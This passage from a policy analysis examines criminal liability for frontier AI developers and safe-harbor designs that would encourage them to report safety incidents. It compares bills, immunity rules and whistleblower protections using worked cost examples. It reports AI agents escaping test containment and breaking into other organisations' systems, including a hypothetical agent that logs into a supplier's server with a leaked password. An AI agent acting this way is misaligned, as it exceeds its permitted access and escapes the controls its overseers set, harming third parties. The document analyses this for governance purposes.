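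The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois create no criminal offenses. Britain's Online Safety Act, which covers some chatbots, lets prosecutors charge senior managers personally if their company fails to answer the regulator's demands for information. This liability is closer to a concealment offense than to anything Hawley or Sanders proposes. Slabe also led the introduction of Australian workplace manslaughter offenses, under which company officers face up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a death at work. An AI-controlled machine could presumably cause such a death.

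### How repeated incidents help to prove knowledge

Before July 2026, an AI executive could plausibly have been surprised that a model under test had attacked another company. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed intrusions. Elimu Kajunju's argument that developers can no longer plead ignorance is therefore strong if the legal standard is what a reasonable developer should have known.

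The case is weaker if prosecutors have to prove actual knowledge, because knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that a particular agent is about to. California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If, for illustration, 80 escapes came from 100,000 test runs, the chance of an escape in any one run would be 0.08%, so an engineer starting a test could honestly expect no escape. But over the next 10,000 runs the company should expect about eight escapes, and the chance of at least one would be more than 99.9%.

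A prosecutor would emphasize the second figure, and a defense lawyer would emphasize the first. Courts have often been reluctant to treat this kind of statistical certainty as criminal knowledge. For example, a skyscraper builder can predict that some workers will die, but those deaths aren't treated as knowing homicide. The Justice Department's policy on hacking charges also favors the defense, because it has prosecutors consider what the defendant knew "at the time of the defendant's conduct". Recklessness is easier to prove, since a prosecutor only has to show that the company knew the risk was substantial and ran the tests without adequate containment.

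Either way, the total comes from the developer's own records. A company that publishes its escape rate gives prosecutors a number to show a jury, while a company that never counts its escapes can be accused of carelessness but not of knowing the figure. Public incidents at other companies partly correct this imbalance because they put every developer on notice, including those that don't count their own escapes. A company that discloses its incidents therefore increases the legal risk for competitors that disclose nothing, as well as for itself.

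### What prosecution adds to damages

Supporters of prosecution argue that lawsuits don't do enough. Slabe writes that damages "only move money between two parties" and don't condemn the conduct. Damages also require a victim who is willing to sue. Hugging Face, for example, relies on good relations with AI developers and chose to work with OpenAI on repairs.

Others think money is a powerful deterrent. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that financial liability gives companies a direct incentive to find risks and build protections before releasing a model. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act to help third parties bring civil suits against AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). At the September hearing, Paul Ohm suggested letting people attacked by an AI agent sue its developers and deployers under the hacking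 law, LaCasse reported.

Slabe is right that victims may not sue, but state attorneys general can. In its civil suit against OpenAI, California already seeks most of what Slabe wants from a criminal court, including restraint and compelled reform. A criminal law would mainly add the stigma of a conviction and, if it applies to individuals, prison.

Prison might deter carelessness better than damages, because shareholders and insurers can pay an executive's damages but can't serve the sentence. Damages also deter less when the harm would exceed the company's assets. But the features that make prison a strong deterrent to carelessness also strongly deter reporting. An executive can weigh the cost of settling a civil case against the benefits of candor, but few would accept even a modest chance of prison for the sake of the company's reputation.

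### What a careful developer risks

Slabe says that a responsible lab "would have little to worry about". Opponents reply that words like "reckless" and "reasonable" are so vague that no developer can be sure it counts as responsible, so every report carries legal risk.

Suppose a conviction costs the decision-maker 100. Prosecutors bring charges over half of the incidents they learn about, an unreported incident has a one-in-ten chance of surfacing, and the decision-maker values candor at 20. The outcome then depends on how likely the reasonable-precautions defense is to succeed:

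| Chance that the defense succeeds | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Difference | Choice if candor is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 4 | 36 | Stay silent |
| 50% | 25 | 2.5 | 22.5 | Stay silent |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | Report |

The defense reduces the expected penalties for reporting and for staying silent in the same proportion, so it never makes reporting the better choice by itself. It only narrows the gap between them, and in this example the benefits of reporting outweigh that gap once the defense has more than about a 56% chance of succeeding. A careful developer that is 90% sure of its defense will report, but the same developer with the same safeguards will stay silent if vague wording reduces its confidence to 50%.

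Both sides are therefore partly right. Careful developers would have little to fear from a clear standard, but there is no agreement yet on what counts as adequate containment of a frontier model, and juries would judge a developer's containment after seeing it fail. Slabe also expects that offenses like these will rarely produce convictions. That should reassure careful companies, but also careless ones unless prosecutors can reliably tell the two apart.

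A similar defense failed in a British bribery case, even though the company had reported itself. Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment contractor with about 30 employees, discovered in 2014 that its managing director had arranged bribes to win contracts. Its new chief executive investigated, dismissed those involved and reported the matter to the police. Prosecutors charged the company anyway, and in 2018 a jury rejected its argument that it had adequate procedures. Skansen had stopped trading by then, so the judge imposed no penalty.

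Skansen had little written policy on bribery, and its lawyers argued that a small company didn't need much. A frontier developer would have far more written policy to show a jury. Britain has also become more lenient toward companies that report themselves. Since April 2025 its Serious Fraud Office has promised that, barring exceptional circumstances, it will offer them negotiations over a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid conviction. Only organizations can get these agreements, so an executive who approved the report could still face trial.

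## Safe-harbor designs for frontier AI

A law that threatens AI executives with prison could also spare those who report safety incidents. No jurisdiction has enacted that combination for frontier AI. Several proposals offer developers a safe harbor, but most would protect companies from lawsuits and do little for an executive who fears prosecution.

### What a safe harbor has to settle

The Justice Department's policy on corporate crime protects companies, while aviation schemes protect pilots and controllers. At an AI developer, the engineer who ran the test, the head of security, the general counsel and the chief executive may all have to approve a report. Any of them who would still face prosecution has a reason to object, so a safe harbor that leaves one of them out may fail even if it protects the others generously.

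A report can lead to prosecution, regulatory penalties, lawsuits and bad publicity, and few safe-harbor designs remove all of these risks. Use immunity stops prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence, but they can still read it to learn which logs to demand. A legislature can also bar any evidence that prosecutors find through the report. American courts already apply this broader rule when the government forces a witness to testify. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that their evidence came from an independent source.

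If a safe harbor bars prosecutors from using both a disclosure and any evidence derived from it, they must prove that their evidence came from an independent source, which can be very hard. In 1990 an appeals court set aside Oliver North's convictions in the Iran-Contra affair because trial witnesses might have drawn on testimony that North had given Congress under immunity. When an incident has left traces only in a developer's own logs, prosecutors may have no independent source at all, and the safe harbor would amount to immunity from prosecution.

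Most safe harbors require a prompt report, so the rules must define when the reporting period starts. A developer may find an escape in old records, as Anthropic did, and if the period starts with the escape itself, the report will usually be too late. If it starts when any employee could have suspected a problem, as under the EPA's policy, the deadline can pass before an executive hears anything. If it starts once the company has confirmed the facts, the company can delay the deadline by putting off confirmation. Wei and Heim suggest two-stage reports for severe incidents, with a quick first notice and the details later. A safe harbor for near misses could use the same arrangement, with the first notice preserving the developer's protection until the details follow.

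Many regimes also refuse protection once the authorities know about a violation. This rule suits AI poorly, because a victim may report an intrusion without knowing whose agent was responsible, as Hugging Face did. A developer that then identifies itself could still get a penalty reduction, but a smaller one than if it had reported an incident no one had noticed.

Nearly every safe harbor excludes deliberate wrongdoing, and many also exclude recklessness. If the crime is reckless testing, a safe harbor that excludes recklessness protects only people who haven't committed the crime. A legislature could instead exclude specific acts, such as deleting logs or continuing a test after staff warned that an agent had escaped.

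The choice of recipient matters too. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems succeed at both learning from incidents and punishing them, and they suggest building a separate system for each goal. But a neutral recipient isn't enough. The Federal Railroad Administration copied aviation's reporting scheme, including having NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroads took part, and some left because they thought it was ineffective.

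A developer may also have to report an incident to several authorities. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies together impose at least 45 reporting requirements. The Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids this problem for spills and rail accidents by taking one report and passing it to the right agencies. An AI safe harbor could work the same way, but every agency that received the report would have to honor the safe harbor. State prosecutors would have to honor it too, and Congress would have to require that by statute because a federal agency's policy can't bind them.

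### Proposals for protected reporting

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early system for sharing safety information. Developers would report near misses and dangerous capabilities as well as harm. Governments, other participating developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, but only governments would see commercially sensitive details of how a company built its models. Competitors could receive reports without the developer's name, but the government would normally know who had sent them.

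Kolt and colleagues noted that legal exposure could deter reporting and that a duty to disclose test results could deter rigorous testing. They proposed a safe harbor, modeled on environmental and financial regulation, from liability arising from participation in the reporting scheme. They didn't specify whether it would cover crimes or executives. Their paper relied on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so the paper is now useful mainly for its ideas.

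One of those ideas, which needs no prosecutor, is for developers to pay money into a fund before joining and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. If a developer has $100 million at stake and a hidden incident has a one-in-ten chance of coming out, staying silent adds an expected cost of $10 million. Shareholders bear that loss, so a chief executive who fears prison might still hide the incident. Another idea rewards candor directly by giving other developers' reports only to developers that contribute information.

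Wei and Heim list questions lawmakers should settle in advance, including what liability a report creates, whether courts can obtain it and how antitrust law treats sharing between competitors, but they don't draft a safe harbor. They cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports for a lawsuit. Physicians' stated intentions are weak evidence about AI executives, but they suggest that keeping reports out of lawsuits matters to people who rarely face prison.

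The most detailed federal text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee. The bill would make many near misses reportable. Under the state laws, a developer must report losing control of a model only if this causes death or injury. The July text has no such condition and doesn't define "loss of control", so an agent's escape from a test environment could require a report within 72 hours even if nothing else happened.

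The bill offers developers little in return. Reports would be confidential and available only to officials who needed the information. But any state attorney general could opt in to receive them and then sue over violations of the reporting rules. The reporting section doesn't limit the use of reports as evidence. The bill exempts outside verifiers' assessments from federal public-records requests, but incident reports could be withheld only under the general exceptions for trade secrets and similar material.

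The FRONTIER Act would give generous immunity to the licensed organizations that check the largest developers' safety practices, but not to the developers themselves. Nobody could sue these organizations over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which a plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

Penalties for silence would be much higher than under state law. A company could owe up to $1 million per day of violation, or up to $30 million for a report filed 30 days late. In the reporting inequality, the bill raises K for the company but barely changes the executive's personal incentives. Its only criminal provision, described in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), covers willful violations of an emergency order to restrict a model, which an executive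 can avoid by obeying the order.

Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have displaced state rules on incident reporting, but the revised one would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If so, protection in the federal law alone wouldn't stop a state from using a report that its own law required.

Another proposal in the House relies more on outside scrutiny. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced in November what seems to be the basis of the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. Transformer reports that the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The evaluators would make hidden incidents more likely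 to come out, but the liability would give developers more to lose by reporting them. Reducing penalties for developers that self-report would therefore be more useful here than in a bill that only requires disclosure.

Anthropic has also drafted a bill. Politico obtained the confidential text in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators, whom developers could pay, would have to tell the Commerce Department about certain imminent risks within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The government could block only models that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

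One advantage of the evaluators' duty for disclosure is that the person who must warn the government isn't the executive who might go to prison. But evaluators can report only what they find, and most near misses would fall far below the threshold.

The EU's code of practice states that, for developers that sign it, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Signing may also reduce a fine, because the AI Act requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting one. The Act doesn't specify the size of any reduction or tie it to a particular report, so a lawyer can't tell a client how much disclosure would save. The fines also apply to companies, and the code can't prevent a national prosecutor from charging an executive under other laws.

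### Shields in exchange for published documents

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil suits when a doctor, lawyer, or other professional uses their product and it makes an error. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documentation about the model and describe its known limitations. The protection wouldn't cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

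The RISE Act would give companies some reason to disclose new problems, because a developer that discovers a significant new kind of failure would have to update its documents within 30 days or lose the protection. It would also give them a reason not to look for failures, since the 30 days start only when the developer discovers one. Because the Act concerns errors in professional services, it would not protect an executive whose company's AI agent has broken into another company's systems.

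Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed, would cover much larger disasters. It would shield a frontier developer from liability for harm such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, provided the developer had published its safety protocol and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Neither bill is law.

Under SB 3444, a developer that published all the required documents about its precautions could have claimed the shield without telling anyone about its near misses, unless a court decided that the silence was reckless. The bill would therefore not have rewarded companies for disclosing that their precautions had failed.

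In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn against broad liability shields for developers that submit to audits. They write that almost everyone would be worse off if a company could get a shield by hiring unqualified auditors for a shallow review. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that the best available precautions couldn't plausibly have prevented. That situation is very different from one in which a company loses control of its own test agents.

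### Protection for auditors and outside researchers

Brundage and colleagues do recommend a safe harbor for auditors and independent researchers. A developer whose share price fell after a critical report could ruin a small auditing firm with a lawsuit. Researchers who probe a model for dangerous behavior may break its terms of service and lose their accounts or face more serious consequences.

The proposed safe harbor would protect researchers from both lawsuits and account suspensions. Researchers would have to follow published rules, report their findings responsibly and avoid taking or misusing sensitive data. In a dispute, a court or other decision-maker could check afterward whether the researchers had met these conditions. Developers could offer much of this protection by contract, without new legislation. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a similar policy that prosecutors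 should decline to charge good-faith security research under hacking law.

Safe harbors for outside researchers matter for disclosure because these researchers can find what developers miss or hide. For example, outside researchers uncovered OpenAI's takeover of a German wiki. But these safe harbors don't protect executives who report their own company's incidents, although people often use the term "safe harbor" for both kinds of protection.

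| Proposal | Whom it protects | From what | In return for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Developers | Liability arising from their reports | Joining the reporting system | Academic proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed verifiers | Most lawsuits over catastrophes | Holding a license | Since revised, not law |
| EU code of practice | Signatories | Possibly part of a fine | Commitments under the code | In use |
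| RISE Act | Developers | Lawsuits over errors in professional use | Publishing and updating documents | Not law |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Frontier developers | Liability for very large harms | Publishing safety documents | Not law |
| Brundage and colleagues | Auditors and researchers | Lawsuits and account suspensions | Following good practice | Academic proposal |

None of these clearly protects an executive from prosecution over an incident that the executive reports.

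### When protection for cyber threat sharing lapsed

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encouraged companies to tell each other and the government about hacking attempts. It protected a company from lawsuits for sharing technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious web address, if the company first removed irrelevant personal data. The law also exempted the shared information from public-records requests, gave companies an antitrust exception and stopped regulators from using the information to punish companies' lawful activities.

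These protections expired on September 30, 2025, and the federal government shut down the next day. Congress temporarily restored them on November 12. Before the lapse, some in the industry had warned that sharing could fall by 80% or more. Sharing did not obviously fall that far during those six weeks. Several industry groups told their members to keep sharing, and many members already had agreements with each other that limited the legal risk. Company lawyers had more reason to be cautious about sending information to the government.

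Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of what companies shared before, during and after the lapse. Even a good count would be hard to interpret, because the shutdown sent home about two-thirds of the staff at the cybersecurity agency that receives the information, and companies may have expected Congress to restore the protections soon.

Legal protection does not by itself keep organizations sharing information. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the volume of information passing through the government's automated sharing system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, although liability protections were in force throughout. A major contributor had stopped sharing, and the agency had done little to recruit others. An AI safe harbor could likewise go unused if developers got nothing useful back.

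The lapse is also a weak guide to AI because a company that shares a hacker's web address is reporting someone else's crime, while a developer that reports an escaped agent is disclosing its own failure. Developers would therefore probably react more strongly to losing legal protection than those companies did.

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have proposed amending the 2027 defense bill to address collaboration on "adversarial threats and AI security risks". The amendment borrows definitions from the 2015 law, according to the Congressional Record. Judging by its title, it is more likely to help developers warn each other about hackers than disclose what their own AI agents have done.

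### One near miss under three designs

Suppose Congress has made executives criminally liable for reckless testing. In March, an agent being tested at a frontier developer finds a leaked password, logs in to a supplier's server and logs out without changing anything, and nobody notices. In May, an engineer reviewing old logs discovers the login and tells the chief executive.

Suppose a conviction would mean a loss of 100 for the chief executive, and prosecutors who know about the login have a 30% chance of getting one. If the login became known, lawsuits and publicity would add a loss of 10. The login has a 10% chance of coming to light if the company says nothing. Without a safe harbor, the expected loss is 40 from reporting and 4 from silence, so the chief executive stays silent.

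Now consider three laws that try to change this decision:

- **Use immunity.** Prosecutors can't use the report as evidence, but they can demand the logs it describes. The chance of conviction falls only to 20%.
- **Leniency for the company.** The developer avoids prosecution if it reports and hands over evidence about the people responsible. The chance of convicting the chief executive rises to 40%.
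- **Protection for everyone who reports and cooperates.** Neither the company nor its people face prosecution over a near miss if they report it promptly, preserve the logs, fix the fault and tell the supplier. A small chance of conviction remains, say 2%, because a prosecutor might argue that an exclusion applies. The regulator keeps the report confidential, which reduces the other costs from 10 to 3.

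| Design | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Detection probability needed to favor reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbor | 40 | 4 | Silence is never worse |
| Use immunity | 30 | 4 | Above 75% |
| Leniency for the company | 50 | 4 | Silence is always better |
| Protection for everyone | 5 | 4 | Above 12.5% |

The numbers are invented, but the ranking doesn't depend much on them. Leniency for the company leaves the chief executive worse off than no safe harbor would, because the company has to help prosecutors. Such leniency could still lead to a report if the engineer went to the board instead.

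Even under the most generous design, the chief executive in this case loses slightly more by reporting the login than by staying silent, because it is so unlikely to be discovered. A small change would reverse the decision. The chief executive would report if they valued candor at 2 or thought the chance of discovery was 15%.

The third design also helps the supplier more, because the supplier learns that its password has leaked and can change it before a criminal finds it. Under the other two designs, the company could report only to a regulator, and the supplier might learn of the leak later or not at all, unless the law separately required notice.

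### Impunity, trivial reports and victims

One objection to safe harbors is that executives could take dangerous risks and escape punishment by confessing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that liability for severe harm, with "no blanket safe harbor", would give developers' other obligations consequences.

A safe harbor for near misses that nobody has noticed would give up few convictions. If 100 companies each had an incident like the one above and all stayed silent, about ten incidents would come to light and prosecutors would win three convictions. A safe harbor for all of them would give up those three convictions in return for up to 100 reports. If 90% of hidden incidents came to light anyway, it would give up 27 convictions for information that the authorities would mostly have obtained without it.

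But this count leaves out deterrence, since executives who can avoid prison by confessing may take less care. A safe harbor could therefore remove the threat of prison but keep smaller consequences, such as a reduced fine for the company or an order to stop a type of test until it is safe. It could also exclude incidents that have caused serious harm, since victims will often notice these even without disclosure.

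Repeated incidents need a separate rule. A safe harbor that, like the FAA's, covers only a first violation in five years would exclude a company that loses control of its agents as often as OpenAI did. A better rule would deny protection for an incident caused by a fault that the company had already reported and failed to fix.

A regulator could also receive more trivial reports than it can handle. Most disclosures under the EPA's policy concerned paperwork, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act might require a report for every harmless escape. Wei and Heim warn that a very low threshold can overwhelm a reporting system. They also cite one estimate that near misses in medicine are up to 300 times as common as harm, so a regulator running a useful system has to expect many minor reports.

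A reporting threshold that is too high can leave serious incidents unreported. Some states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies then failed to report thefts in which hackers had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. For AI, a regulator could ask for a simple count of minor escapes and a full account of any in which an agent reached someone else's system or hid what it was doing. It could also limit protection to what a report describes, so that disclosing a minor escape wouldn't excuse a serious one.

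The objection about victims is harder to answer. A company could put its most damaging facts in a protected report and then refuse to give them to the people it had harmed. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have already used confidential settlements and broad court orders to keep product defects from the public.

A law can reduce this danger by protecting the report but leaving logs and other ordinary records available in civil suits, as American law does for hospitals. It can also require companies to notify victims in order to qualify for protection. Both steps make reporting more expensive, because notified victims can sue. But the company bears most of the cost of lawsuits, and it can buy insurance or set money aside. A safe harbor could therefore remove the threat of prosecution and leave victims' claims intact. Some companies would still not report because they fear lawsuits, but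 the safe harbor would address the added fear of criminal liability.

Warning other developers about a hazard need not reveal who was at fault. Kolt and colleagues would let a report describe the hazard without disclosing the model's design or training data. Competitors may still guess the source, as Kolt and colleagues partly concede. A regulator could make this harder by waiting for several similar reports before issuing a warning, though a dangerous software flaw might not leave time for that.

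### Whistleblower protection and the chance of detection

The chief executive in the example stays silent because the login will probably never come out, but the engineer who found it could report it. If staff reports raise the chance of detection from 10% to 30%, the expected loss from silence rises from 4 to 12. Under the design that protects everyone, the expected loss from reporting is 5, so the chief executive reports. Under use immunity it is 30, so the chief executive still stays silent. Whistleblower protection and a safe harbor therefore work better together than either does alone.

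California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a "specific and substantial danger", but that standard may be too high for someone who has found one harmless login. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Europe's general whistleblower protection law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Senator Charles Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would give broader protection to people who report AI security problems or violations of law. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and go to federal court if it didn't act. congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists reinstatement and double back pay among the remedies and shows no progress since the bill's introduction.

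Double back pay may be too little at a frontier developer. An engineer who loses two years' salary at $500,000 a year would receive $2 million but might hold company shares worth far more. The bill would also forbid contracts that waive these rights. This matters because OpenAI's departure agreements once put former employees at risk of losing their vested equity if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped those terms in 2024 after they became public.

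The FRONTIER Act's predecessor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, had a section titled "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers." Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* listed employee protections among the draft's main requirements for frontier AI. The sponsors left these protections out of the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the new bill gave whistleblowers no avenue to report violations.

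That complaint is slightly overstated, because the July text would let any member of the public, including an employee, report a critical safety incident confidentially. But the bill would not protect employees if their employer worked out that they had made the report. An employer might do so quickly if only three people had seen the relevant logs.

Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to whistleblowers who reveal that a company has misled its auditors. A bounty could help make up for a lost career. It could also tempt an employee to go straight to the government instead of warning colleagues who could stop an AI agent that is still running. A law could reduce that risk by paying the bounty to employees who raise the problem inside the company first, if the company then fails to report it within a short period.

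The company needs a similar grace period. Without one, a chief executive who hears that an engineer has already called the regulator has nothing left to gain from the safe harbor. The Justice Department allows 120 days, which would be far too long for an escaped agent because other systems may have the same flaw. A few days might be enough for a first notice.

Laws against retaliation protect a person's job and pay, but they usually don't prevent prosecution. An engineer who discovers that a model has escaped its test environment may also have misconfigured the test. If criminal law covered that mistake, the engineer would need the same safe harbor as the chief executive before reporting the escape.
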